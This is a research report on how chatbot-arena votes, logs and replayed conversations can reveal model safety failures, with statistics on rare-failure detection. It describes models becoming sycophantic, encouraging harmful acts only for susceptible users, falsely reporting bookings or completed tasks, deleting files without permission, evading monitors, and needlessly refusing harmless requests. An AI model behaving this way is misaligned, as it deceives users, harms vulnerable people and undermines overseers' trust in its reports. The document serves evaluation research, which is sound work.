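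Kireyev also had trouble finding enough refused requests in ordinary traffic. The study included only models with at least 4,000 English conversations, yet four of the nine models from LMSYS-Chat-1M had too few refusals of risky prompts for a precise estimate. For WildChat, Kireyev collected extra risky conversations and used the restricted version of the dataset, because the public version leaves out conversations flagged by a moderation filter. Estimates of harmful use based on the public version would therefore be far too low.

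A filter's flags are also a poor measure of danger. The filter can flag a violent scene in a novel and pass a politely worded chemistry question whose answer would help someone make a poison. The flagged share shows roughly how often people raise sensitive subjects, but not how often a model gave dangerous help.

### Preference, truth and harm

A confident but wrong answer can win a vote, especially from someone who doesn't know the subject. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, although they liked genuine answers best. A variant that refuses to answer could therefore lose to one that makes something up. Explaining the refusal can reduce this disadvantage. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

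People may also base their view of what a model should do partly on what it did. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants chatted with models that refused in different ways and rated how ethically appropriate the responses were. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in the ratings, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. If voters think the same way, their votes are weak evidence about whether a particular refusal was justified.

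A single vote also leaves out any doubts the voter had about the winner. HUMAINE asked participants to compare models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and to name an overall winner. In about 17% of decisive votes, the overall loser was ahead on at least one of these four criteria. Cases in which participants chose one model overall but trusted the other more were concentrated in subjects such as health, law and relationships. On Arena, an answer that the voter preferred but trusted less would count as an ordinary win.

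Prolific also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness and trustworthiness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Participants seemed to prefer livelier responses.

Even a perfect record of arena voters' preferences might not predict how a model's eventual users will react. In HUMAINE, several DeepSeek and Qwen models ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models did better in the UK. A released product may also reach children, people in distress and people who rely on its advice, and an arena's voters need not include any of these groups.

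Still, voters can be better than safety tests at catching some faults. A model is less useful when it refuses a harmless joke or lectures someone who asked an innocent question, and researchers treat excessive refusal as a harm in its own right. In Pasch's data, about three-quarters of the total penalty for ethical refusals came from prompts that the filter had not flagged. In HUMAINE, more effective answers that won without the help of length or flattery outnumbered less effective ones that won with it by about 2.5 to 1, which is also some reassurance about voters' judgement.

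A provider could use this evidence better by reading the prompts its variants refused and separating needless refusals from justified ones. If one variant won more battles because it stopped refusing harmless requests, its higher score would be a good reason to prefer it. If it had also started answering dangerous requests, the provider would see this in the conversations, even though it hardly affected the score.

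## Training experiments: what happens when models are tuned to please voters

A provider can use Arena votes to choose a variant, and it can also train its models on the data it receives from Arena. Vote records show only what people preferred, so researchers have to train a model to win votes and then measure something other than its popularity to find out what else changes.

### Fine-tuning on Arena data

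*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a small experiment in which researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, training each copy further on selected examples. Each copy received about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 batches of 128, and only the mixture differed. Arena data made up 0% of the first copy's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code.

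The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, to see whether any gain carried over to other tasks.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
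|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The third copy won 49.9% of the time against the same opponent, compared with 23.5% for the first. On Arena's scale, that difference is worth about 205 points, and the first 30% of Arena data accounts for about 154 of them. Memorised prompts can explain only a small part of the gain. In Cohere's records, about 9% of one month's prompts closely matched prompts from the month before. If the same share of ArenaHard prompts had close matches in the training data, winning every one of them would have added at most 7 percentage points.

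The copy trained on the most Arena data scored almost as well on MMLU as the copy trained on none, though it should have done worst if Arena data had damaged the model's general knowledge. The researchers trained each mixture only once, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The experiment shows that a large gain on Arena-style prompts brought no gain on MMLU, but not that the gain came at the expense of knowledge.

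LMArena objected that a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge does not represent Arena, which is a fair criticism of the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues pointed out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes existing models and could fall once developers train for the test. AI judges also differ from voters, for example in how they treat refusals. But LMArena itself published ArenaHard, and developers widely use it to predict how a model will do on Arena, so it would be surprising if none of the gain carried over.

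Singh and colleagues were interested in fairness between providers. They measured knowledge but not safety, so their results do not show whether the copies trained on Arena data flattered users more or refused fewer dangerous requests.

### Whether voters reward agreement

Researchers have studied one possible side effect, sycophancy, in much more detail. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that models learn from human judgements to give such answers.

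In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature influenced the human judge. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the judge chose. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and judges also favored truthful answers.

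In a second test, crowdworkers chose between a helpful correction of a common misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves, and an Arena voter who has just typed a mistaken claim may be less willing to vote for a correction.

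*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Meta researchers, analysed 12,759 Arena examples in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The two answers were equally agreeable in about half of the cases. The answer the user voted for was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, so when the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time.

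The researchers also calculated the gap for different kinds of claim, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They compared Arena with HH-RLHF and with Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from people in five countries.

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
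| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and strongest where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits the other two datasets better than Arena, where the gap was largest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as those a user might make about a quarrel. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

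These figures are rough. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for one that small would be at least 14 points either way. The two answers in an Arena battle usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won because it was better in other ways. The grader agreed with the majority of human raters on 92% of 299 test examples, which is good, but its mistakes could still affect a gap of 8.6 points.

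### How much preference training adds

Voters' preference for agreement matters less if training on preferences barely changes a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Developers typically train a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, then tune it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured sycophancy after each stage by testing whether the model gave up correct answers when users objected, adopted users' opinions, or validated users who asked about personal dilemmas.

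Most of the sycophancy was present before preference tuning. In all nine combinations of model family and test, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was 0.3 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion test for OLMo 3, came after preference tuning, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

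This revises the 2023 explanation but doesn't refute it. Sharma and colleagues had noticed that a version of Claude was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and inferred that earlier training contributed. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models wrote many of the example answers used for fine-tuning. Those models had been through preference tuning themselves, so human preferences may have reached the small models indirectly. In all three families, preferred answers also scored higher than rejected ones on an internal signal that the researchers had linked to sycophancy.

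The effect also depends on which models wrote the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used OLMo 3's training procedure with preference data from various pairs of "teacher" models. The relative sycophancy of the two teachers strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became, although no example was openly sycophantic. The signal was spread thinly across the dataset, so filtering reduced it only when the researchers discarded much of the data.

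Arena votes similarly compare answers from different models. If the models that win most often are also more sycophantic, a company that trains on their winning answers could copy the sycophancy along with the quality, and its staff might see nothing wrong in any single conversation. The study did not test this on Arena votes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF, but used an AI judge rather than voters to provide the reward. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote pairs of instructions for the judge, one emphasising a value and the other its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for the value wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.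 Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Training a model to be friendly can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models tuned for warmth gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the prompt also stated a user's belief. A provider that trains for the cheerful tone voters like should check whether accuracy has fallen, even though that preference looks harmless in Arena's statistics.

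### Learning from audiences and susceptible users

In these experiments a model becomes somewhat more agreeable towards everyone, but a model could also learn to behave badly only towards people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the user told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

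The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to the others. It distinguished the groups by details of the users' backgrounds, and the result held even when the susceptible users were no longer described as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this model from the original.

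Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that an AI judge considered harmful, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues noted that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them. The model doesn't know who arena voters are either, but they write their own prompts, which may reveal that they are lonely, angry or credulous. A model that treated a few such people badly and everyone else well could still get an excellent score.

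The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the susceptible users to be exploitable. Two studies from 2025 partly address this. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also used simulated people, but gave them a choice like the one in an Arena battle. Twenty simulated audience members read two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about the same subject and chose one. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the messages the majority preferred, and in some versions also on the audience's reasons.

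The trained models won more often in nearly every case. Problems such as misrepresentation or disinformation also increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The most widely quoted increase was 188.6% more disinformation in social media posts, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was disinformation from the other model, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same training method.

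El and Zou tested only one of these results with real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the ability to persuade simulated customers carried over to humans. But that model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches across the 1,024 test products. The human test therefore adds little to the evidence that training on audience choices makes messages less honest.

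*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test on real users of a chat product. The researchers trained two versions of a model to attract "Love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and randomly assigned users to these versions or to the original. Both trained versions received more of these reactions, and their tone became more positive and bubbly. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, apparently because that earned reactions. These side effects are much milder than those in the simulations, but the researchers found them by reading responses, which could easily miss behaviour directed at a small minority of users.

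### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of its own users, who knew whose product they were using, rather than in an arena. It then released the update to everyone and withdrew it within a few days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing how much each change contributed.

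Before the release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations (tests on prepared questions), including those of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it.

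OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had to weigh these impressions against the update's good results. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

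The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and was complete the next day. ChatGPT began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. After two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

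In its first explanation, published on 29 April and quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence of the problem was only qualitative. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give direct feedback before launch.

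OpenAI made one mistake in training the update and another in judging the test results. The training mistake is relevant to arenas only if a provider trains on their votes, but the mistake in judging results applies to any provider that relies on an arena to choose a model. The A/B tests included the same kind of side-by-side choice as an Arena battle, and a favourable result helped persuade the company to release a model with a serious fault. Users may have been right about which answers they liked, but OpenAI had no measure that would have shown what made them likeable.

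An arena test would probably have missed the problem too, since votes are also short-term feedback. Arena battles also normally give the model only the current conversation, whereas a product such as ChatGPT may add saved information about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile before a question, all 14 models they tested became more likely to agree wrongly, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

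Wide use exposed the fault within days, partly through users' own feedback. Many conversations can therefore reveal a behavioural problem if someone studies what the model does as well as how often people approve.

### Training on votes and choosing among finished variants

The evidence is fairly strong that training on preferences can change a model in unwanted ways, though the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. None of these studies trained a model on Arena votes and then measured its safety. Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data but did not test for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters favored agreement, but they did not train a model on the votes.

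There is even less evidence about a provider that trains its variants in some other way and uses votes only to pick one. Choosing by votes can make the provider more likely to release a variant with a particular behaviour, but only if one of the variants already has it. Training, by contrast, adjusts the model itself over thousands of steps and can strengthen a behaviour that was rare at the start.

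In the closest comparison, Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgements to score answers. When they generated up to 32 answers to each prompt with an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, two forms of sycophancy decreased: adapting answers to the user's beliefs and repeating the user's mistakes. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning against the same preference model, it repeated users' mistakes more often and its feedback became more biased towards what they liked. The starting models and prompts may explain some of this difference. Picking the best answer to each prompt also differs from picking one variant to answer every prompt.

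The effect of choosing a variant depends on how closely sycophancy and arena scores go together within a provider's own set of variants. If both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of r, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will on average be more sycophantic than a typical one by

2.00 × r standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the difference would be 0.6 standard deviations. That could be important if the variants differ widely in sycophancy and trivial if they are similar. With a negative correlation, voters would favour the less sycophantic variants. The Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed suggest a positive correlation, but they mostly compare models from different families, so they are a poor guide to one provider's variants. A provider could measure the correlation directly by running the same sycophancy test on every variant before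 looking at the votes.

The findings about training also apply to a provider that uses the votes or conversations from one round of tests to train its next variants.

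## Calculation: how rare a failure a few thousand conversations can reveal

A provider could read every conversation a variant had on the arena and count its failures, instead of relying on votes. The calculations in the next three subsections are worked examples, not published estimates. They assume that readers recognise every failure, that conversations are independent and equally likely to contain one, and that the provider releases exactly the variant it tested. Real tests will not fully meet these assumptions, so the results are close to the best an arena test could do.

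### When readers find no failures

Suppose readers find no failures in n conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For large n, it is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). A variant with no failures in 3,000 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to about one in a thousand.

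The bound is much weaker for a particular hazard, because most conversations don't involve it. If 1% of prompts involve the hazard, only 30 of the 3,000 conversations test for it. That share is plausible, since Pasch found that models refused a flagged prompt in roughly 1% of battles.

| Share of prompts that touch the hazard | Upper bound on the failure rate for those prompts, after 3,000 conversations | After 1,000 conversations |
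|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% |

The overall bound of 0.1% still holds if the released model's users ask the same mix of questions as the arena's visitors. But a test with no failures would not rule out a model that fails on 9% of hazardous prompts. If these prompts make up 5% of its traffic after release, the model would fail in 0.45% of conversations, more than four times the bound from the arena test.

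If readers notice only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles. A provider with 27 variants could lower the bound to about 0.004% by pooling all 81,000 conversations, but only for failures that are equally common in all the variants. A fault that training introduced into one variant could still appear only in that variant's 3,000 conversations.

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 conversations. If 1.2 billion people each held one conversation a week with the released model, the failure would occur about 1,200 times a week. The provider would need about three million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

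### Why the score barely moves

A provider that looks only at the score would miss failures that are much more common. Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of conversations and turns a win into a loss each time. One percentage point of wins is worth about 7 Arena points, so the fault lowers the score by about 0.7 points. That is far less than the standard error after 3,000 votes, which is 6.3 points. It would take 250,000 votes to reduce the standard error to 0.7 points.

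Even a fault in 1% of conversations would lower the variant's rating by only about 7 points, little more than one standard error. The true effect would usually be smaller, because the variant would have lost some of those battles anyway and some voters would not notice the fault. Someone who asked for dangerous instructions might even vote for the answer that provided them.

### Comparing two variants

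Readers also need many conversations to tell which of two variants fails less often. Suppose one fails in 0.5% of conversations and the other in 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of conversations per variant is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

With 3,000 conversations per variant, the chance of detecting that one variant fails twice as often as the other is about 61%. With Arena's minimum of 1,000, the chance is only about 25%.

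If the failure rates are ten times lower, each variant needs about 47,000 conversations. If the original rates apply only to hazardous prompts, and 1% of prompts are hazardous, each variant needs about 470,000. A provider can therefore use arena conversations to compare variants on common faults, such as needless refusals, but not on rare ones.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

An arena conversation usually gives one answer to each prompt, but the model might answer differently next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the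 safest model, OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Repeated answers contain information that a developer can use to predict failures it has not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

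ψ(n) ≈ c + d × log n

Here ψ(n) is the score that about one prompt in n exceeds, and c and d are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to more prompts. With 1,000 prompts, for example, they can measure how risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and predict how risky the riskiest prompt among 100,000 would be.

They tested the method on prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt, each based on 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% were that close. About a third of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler statistical method.

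Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues mention small beta tests as a possible source of prompts, and an arena test could serve as one. The arena supplies only one answer from the variant per prompt, so the provider would have to run each prompt through the variant many more times. Collecting 100 answers to each of 3,000 prompts would produce 300,000 answers, but the extra runs would not require any visitors.

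The forecast would be less reliable for a specific hazard. If only 30 prompts touch on it, the ten highest scores are a third of the sample rather than its extreme. The method also assumes that later users ask the same kinds of questions. The researchers extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while going from 3,000 conversations to 1.2 billion is a 400,000-fold increase.

To estimate each prompt's risk, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, which a provider has but outsiders usually don't, and the researchers tested it only on small models that do not reason before answering.

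Their results also show why a harmless answer to one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked one paraphrase of the same question. An arena test might include only the first wording.

A third method needs only a model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and search for worse ones nearby. They estimate how much rarer the behaviour becomes at each step and multiply the estimates to get the probability of the most extreme behaviour. They needed as few as 200 answers, but measured only excessive length and repetition. The probabilities apply to their artificial prompts,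 not to how often real users would see the behaviour, so the method would need changes to work with arena logs.

### Replaying past conversations

A provider with a popular product can also test a new model on conversations from the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then checks that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of answers with each kind becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

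OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates measured after its release. The last column is a new calculation that assumes arena visitors ask the same mix of questions as ChatGPT users and get one answer per conversation.

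| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Measured per 100,000 answers | Chance of at least one case in 3,000 arena conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | over 99% |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 96% |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 69% |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 65% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 38% |
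| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 13% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 11% |

An arena test would therefore probably contain examples of the most common problems, but about nine times out of ten it would contain no unsafe answer about self-harm. It would take about 81,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without them.

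Replay was good at predicting which problems would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and replay correctly predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, correctly predicted 7. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that error rates on these deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

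Replay did not clearly beat the even simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. Where the rates changed substantially, it was closer in eight of 11 cases. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered in its summary, but the researchers revised them after the release, before looking at the results.

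Replay can detect much rarer failures than an arena test can, but it can still miss the rarest ones. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and says that a million-conversation replay would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Unknown problems are even harder to find. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases. This limit is higher than the roughly 0.0004% that the rule of three gives for a single known failure, because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new problem only after ten examples and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. By the same standard, 3,000 arena conversations would rule out only new problems that affect more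 than about 0.7% of them.

### Whether arena logs could be replayed

None of these studies replayed conversations from Arena. The closest evidence is *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five newer OpenAI models. 95% of the forecast rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in ChatGPT. In the main study's comparison of three of these models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent conversations.

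Most conversations are short in both WildChat and the Arena logs. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and most Arena battles in Pasch's data had only one prompt. Arena's logs are more recent, which should help, but like WildChat they would probably be a poor guide to failures in long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours they linked most closely to such tasks.

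Arena prompts may also look more like tests than ordinary chatbot conversations do, because many people visit an arena to test models. A model given replayed arena prompts might therefore classify them as evaluations more often and behave differently. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, largely because users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

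Even so, replay would avoid two weaknesses of a live arena test. The provider could run the prompts through the exact version it plans to release, and the public would not see the answers. It could also reuse prompts from many earlier tests. If Cohere replayed the 197,217 Arena conversations in its records and found no cases of a known failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate would be about 0.0015%, compared with 0.1% for a single test of 3,000 conversations.

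OpenAI and Google have less need for this, because conversations from their own products represent their users better. Arena logs would be more useful to a small provider without a popular chatbot, or to outside researchers, who could start with the 140,000 conversations that Arena has released. The researchers would first need to check whether Arena had removed sensitive prompts from that data, as the makers of WildChat did from its public version.

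## Logged agent sessions and dedicated safety tests

Chat logs are a poor guide to how a model behaves in long tasks with tools, where it might delete the wrong files or claim to have done work it never did. Arena collects such tasks through its Agent Mode, and in October 2026 it began ranking models by how well they stay within their instructions and report their work truthfully. Providers and government institutes look for similar failures by building situations meant to provoke them.

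### How Arena scores an agent

In Agent Mode, a user gives one model a whole task, such as building a website, and the model plans the steps and carries them out. It can search the web, write files and run commands in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. According to Arena, the site picks a model at random for each session and does not reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback.

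These sessions are much longer than most battles. In one week Arena counted 128,244 sessions, which averaged about 16.5 tool calls each. About 41% included commands, and in nearly a third the model processed at least 128,000 input tokens in its final turn. A model that takes this many steps has many more chances to do something the user did not ask for.

The user sees no rival answer, so Arena cannot use the Bradley–Terry model. Instead, it gives each session an outcome, for example 1 if the user confirmed that a task was done and 0 if the user rejected the result, and compares averages:

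effect of model A = average outcome with model A − average outcome across all models

Arena uses a method it calls causal tracing to compare each model with the average across all models. If users confirmed 62% of model A's tasks and the average was 55%, A's effect would be +7 percentage points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because no model systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users. However, Arena may switch models mid-session when a response seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable. Because these switches happen when a model is performing poorly, its score could depend on how Arena counts the sessions it did not finish.

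The main agent ranking gives equal weight to four measures: how often users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise the model more than they complain, how well it handles corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. All but the last depend on the user's judgement. A user who does not notice that a job is unfinished may confirm it as done, so a false report of completion can raise a model's score. Arena has observed that agents occasionally present a result as complete when they have left part of the request undone, which it calls "bluffing".

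### What the Alignment Index measures

Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October to measure failures of this kind. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, according to Arena. That is about 3,300 sessions per model if each had an equal share, so the index has much the same difficulty with rare failures as an arena test of a few thousand conversations. It covers three kinds of failure:

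| Failure | Arena's definition | Example | What a judge has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | The model acts beyond the user's request or permissions | It deletes files without permission | What the user allowed, including by implication |
| False attribution | The model attributes something to the user that contradicts the evidence | It claims that the user approved a change the user had rejected | What the user wrote earlier in the session |
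| Deceptive completion | The model claims that a task is complete when it is not | It reports a check that it never ran | What the model did, as well as what it reported |

The deleted files and invented checks come from Arena's summary of its findings, but the example of false attribution is hypothetical. Arena's definition of false attribution covers only claims about the user, although UA.News described it more broadly as crediting facts or statements to the wrong source. Deceptive completion includes unintentional false claims to have finished a task, so the index measures reliability, and a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is dishonest.

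Arena defines these failures on its help page but doesn't identify the judge, give an error rate or explain how it combines the three into one score. If it gives them equal weight, as it does the measures in the main agent ranking, a model that often exaggerates its progress could score the same as one that often deletes files. Most users would find the second model much worse. Publishing the three rates separately would let readers apply their own weights.

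People could hardly read 90,000 long sessions, so a language model probably does at least some of the judging. Arena uses one in its main agent ranking to judge whether a command failed because of the agent's mistake. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena used to decide this with fixed rules, which counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge on 12 October, and many models' scores shifted. Judging whether a user permitted an action is harder, because permission can depend on a remark made hours earlier or on what any reasonable person would assume.

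### How judging errors affect the ranking

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce misleading results when the failure it looks for is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* suggests how rare these failures may be. It examined 8,600 transcripts from the public SWE-chat dataset and from its researchers' own coding agents. AI judges looked for overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task done, and for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review process without permission. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

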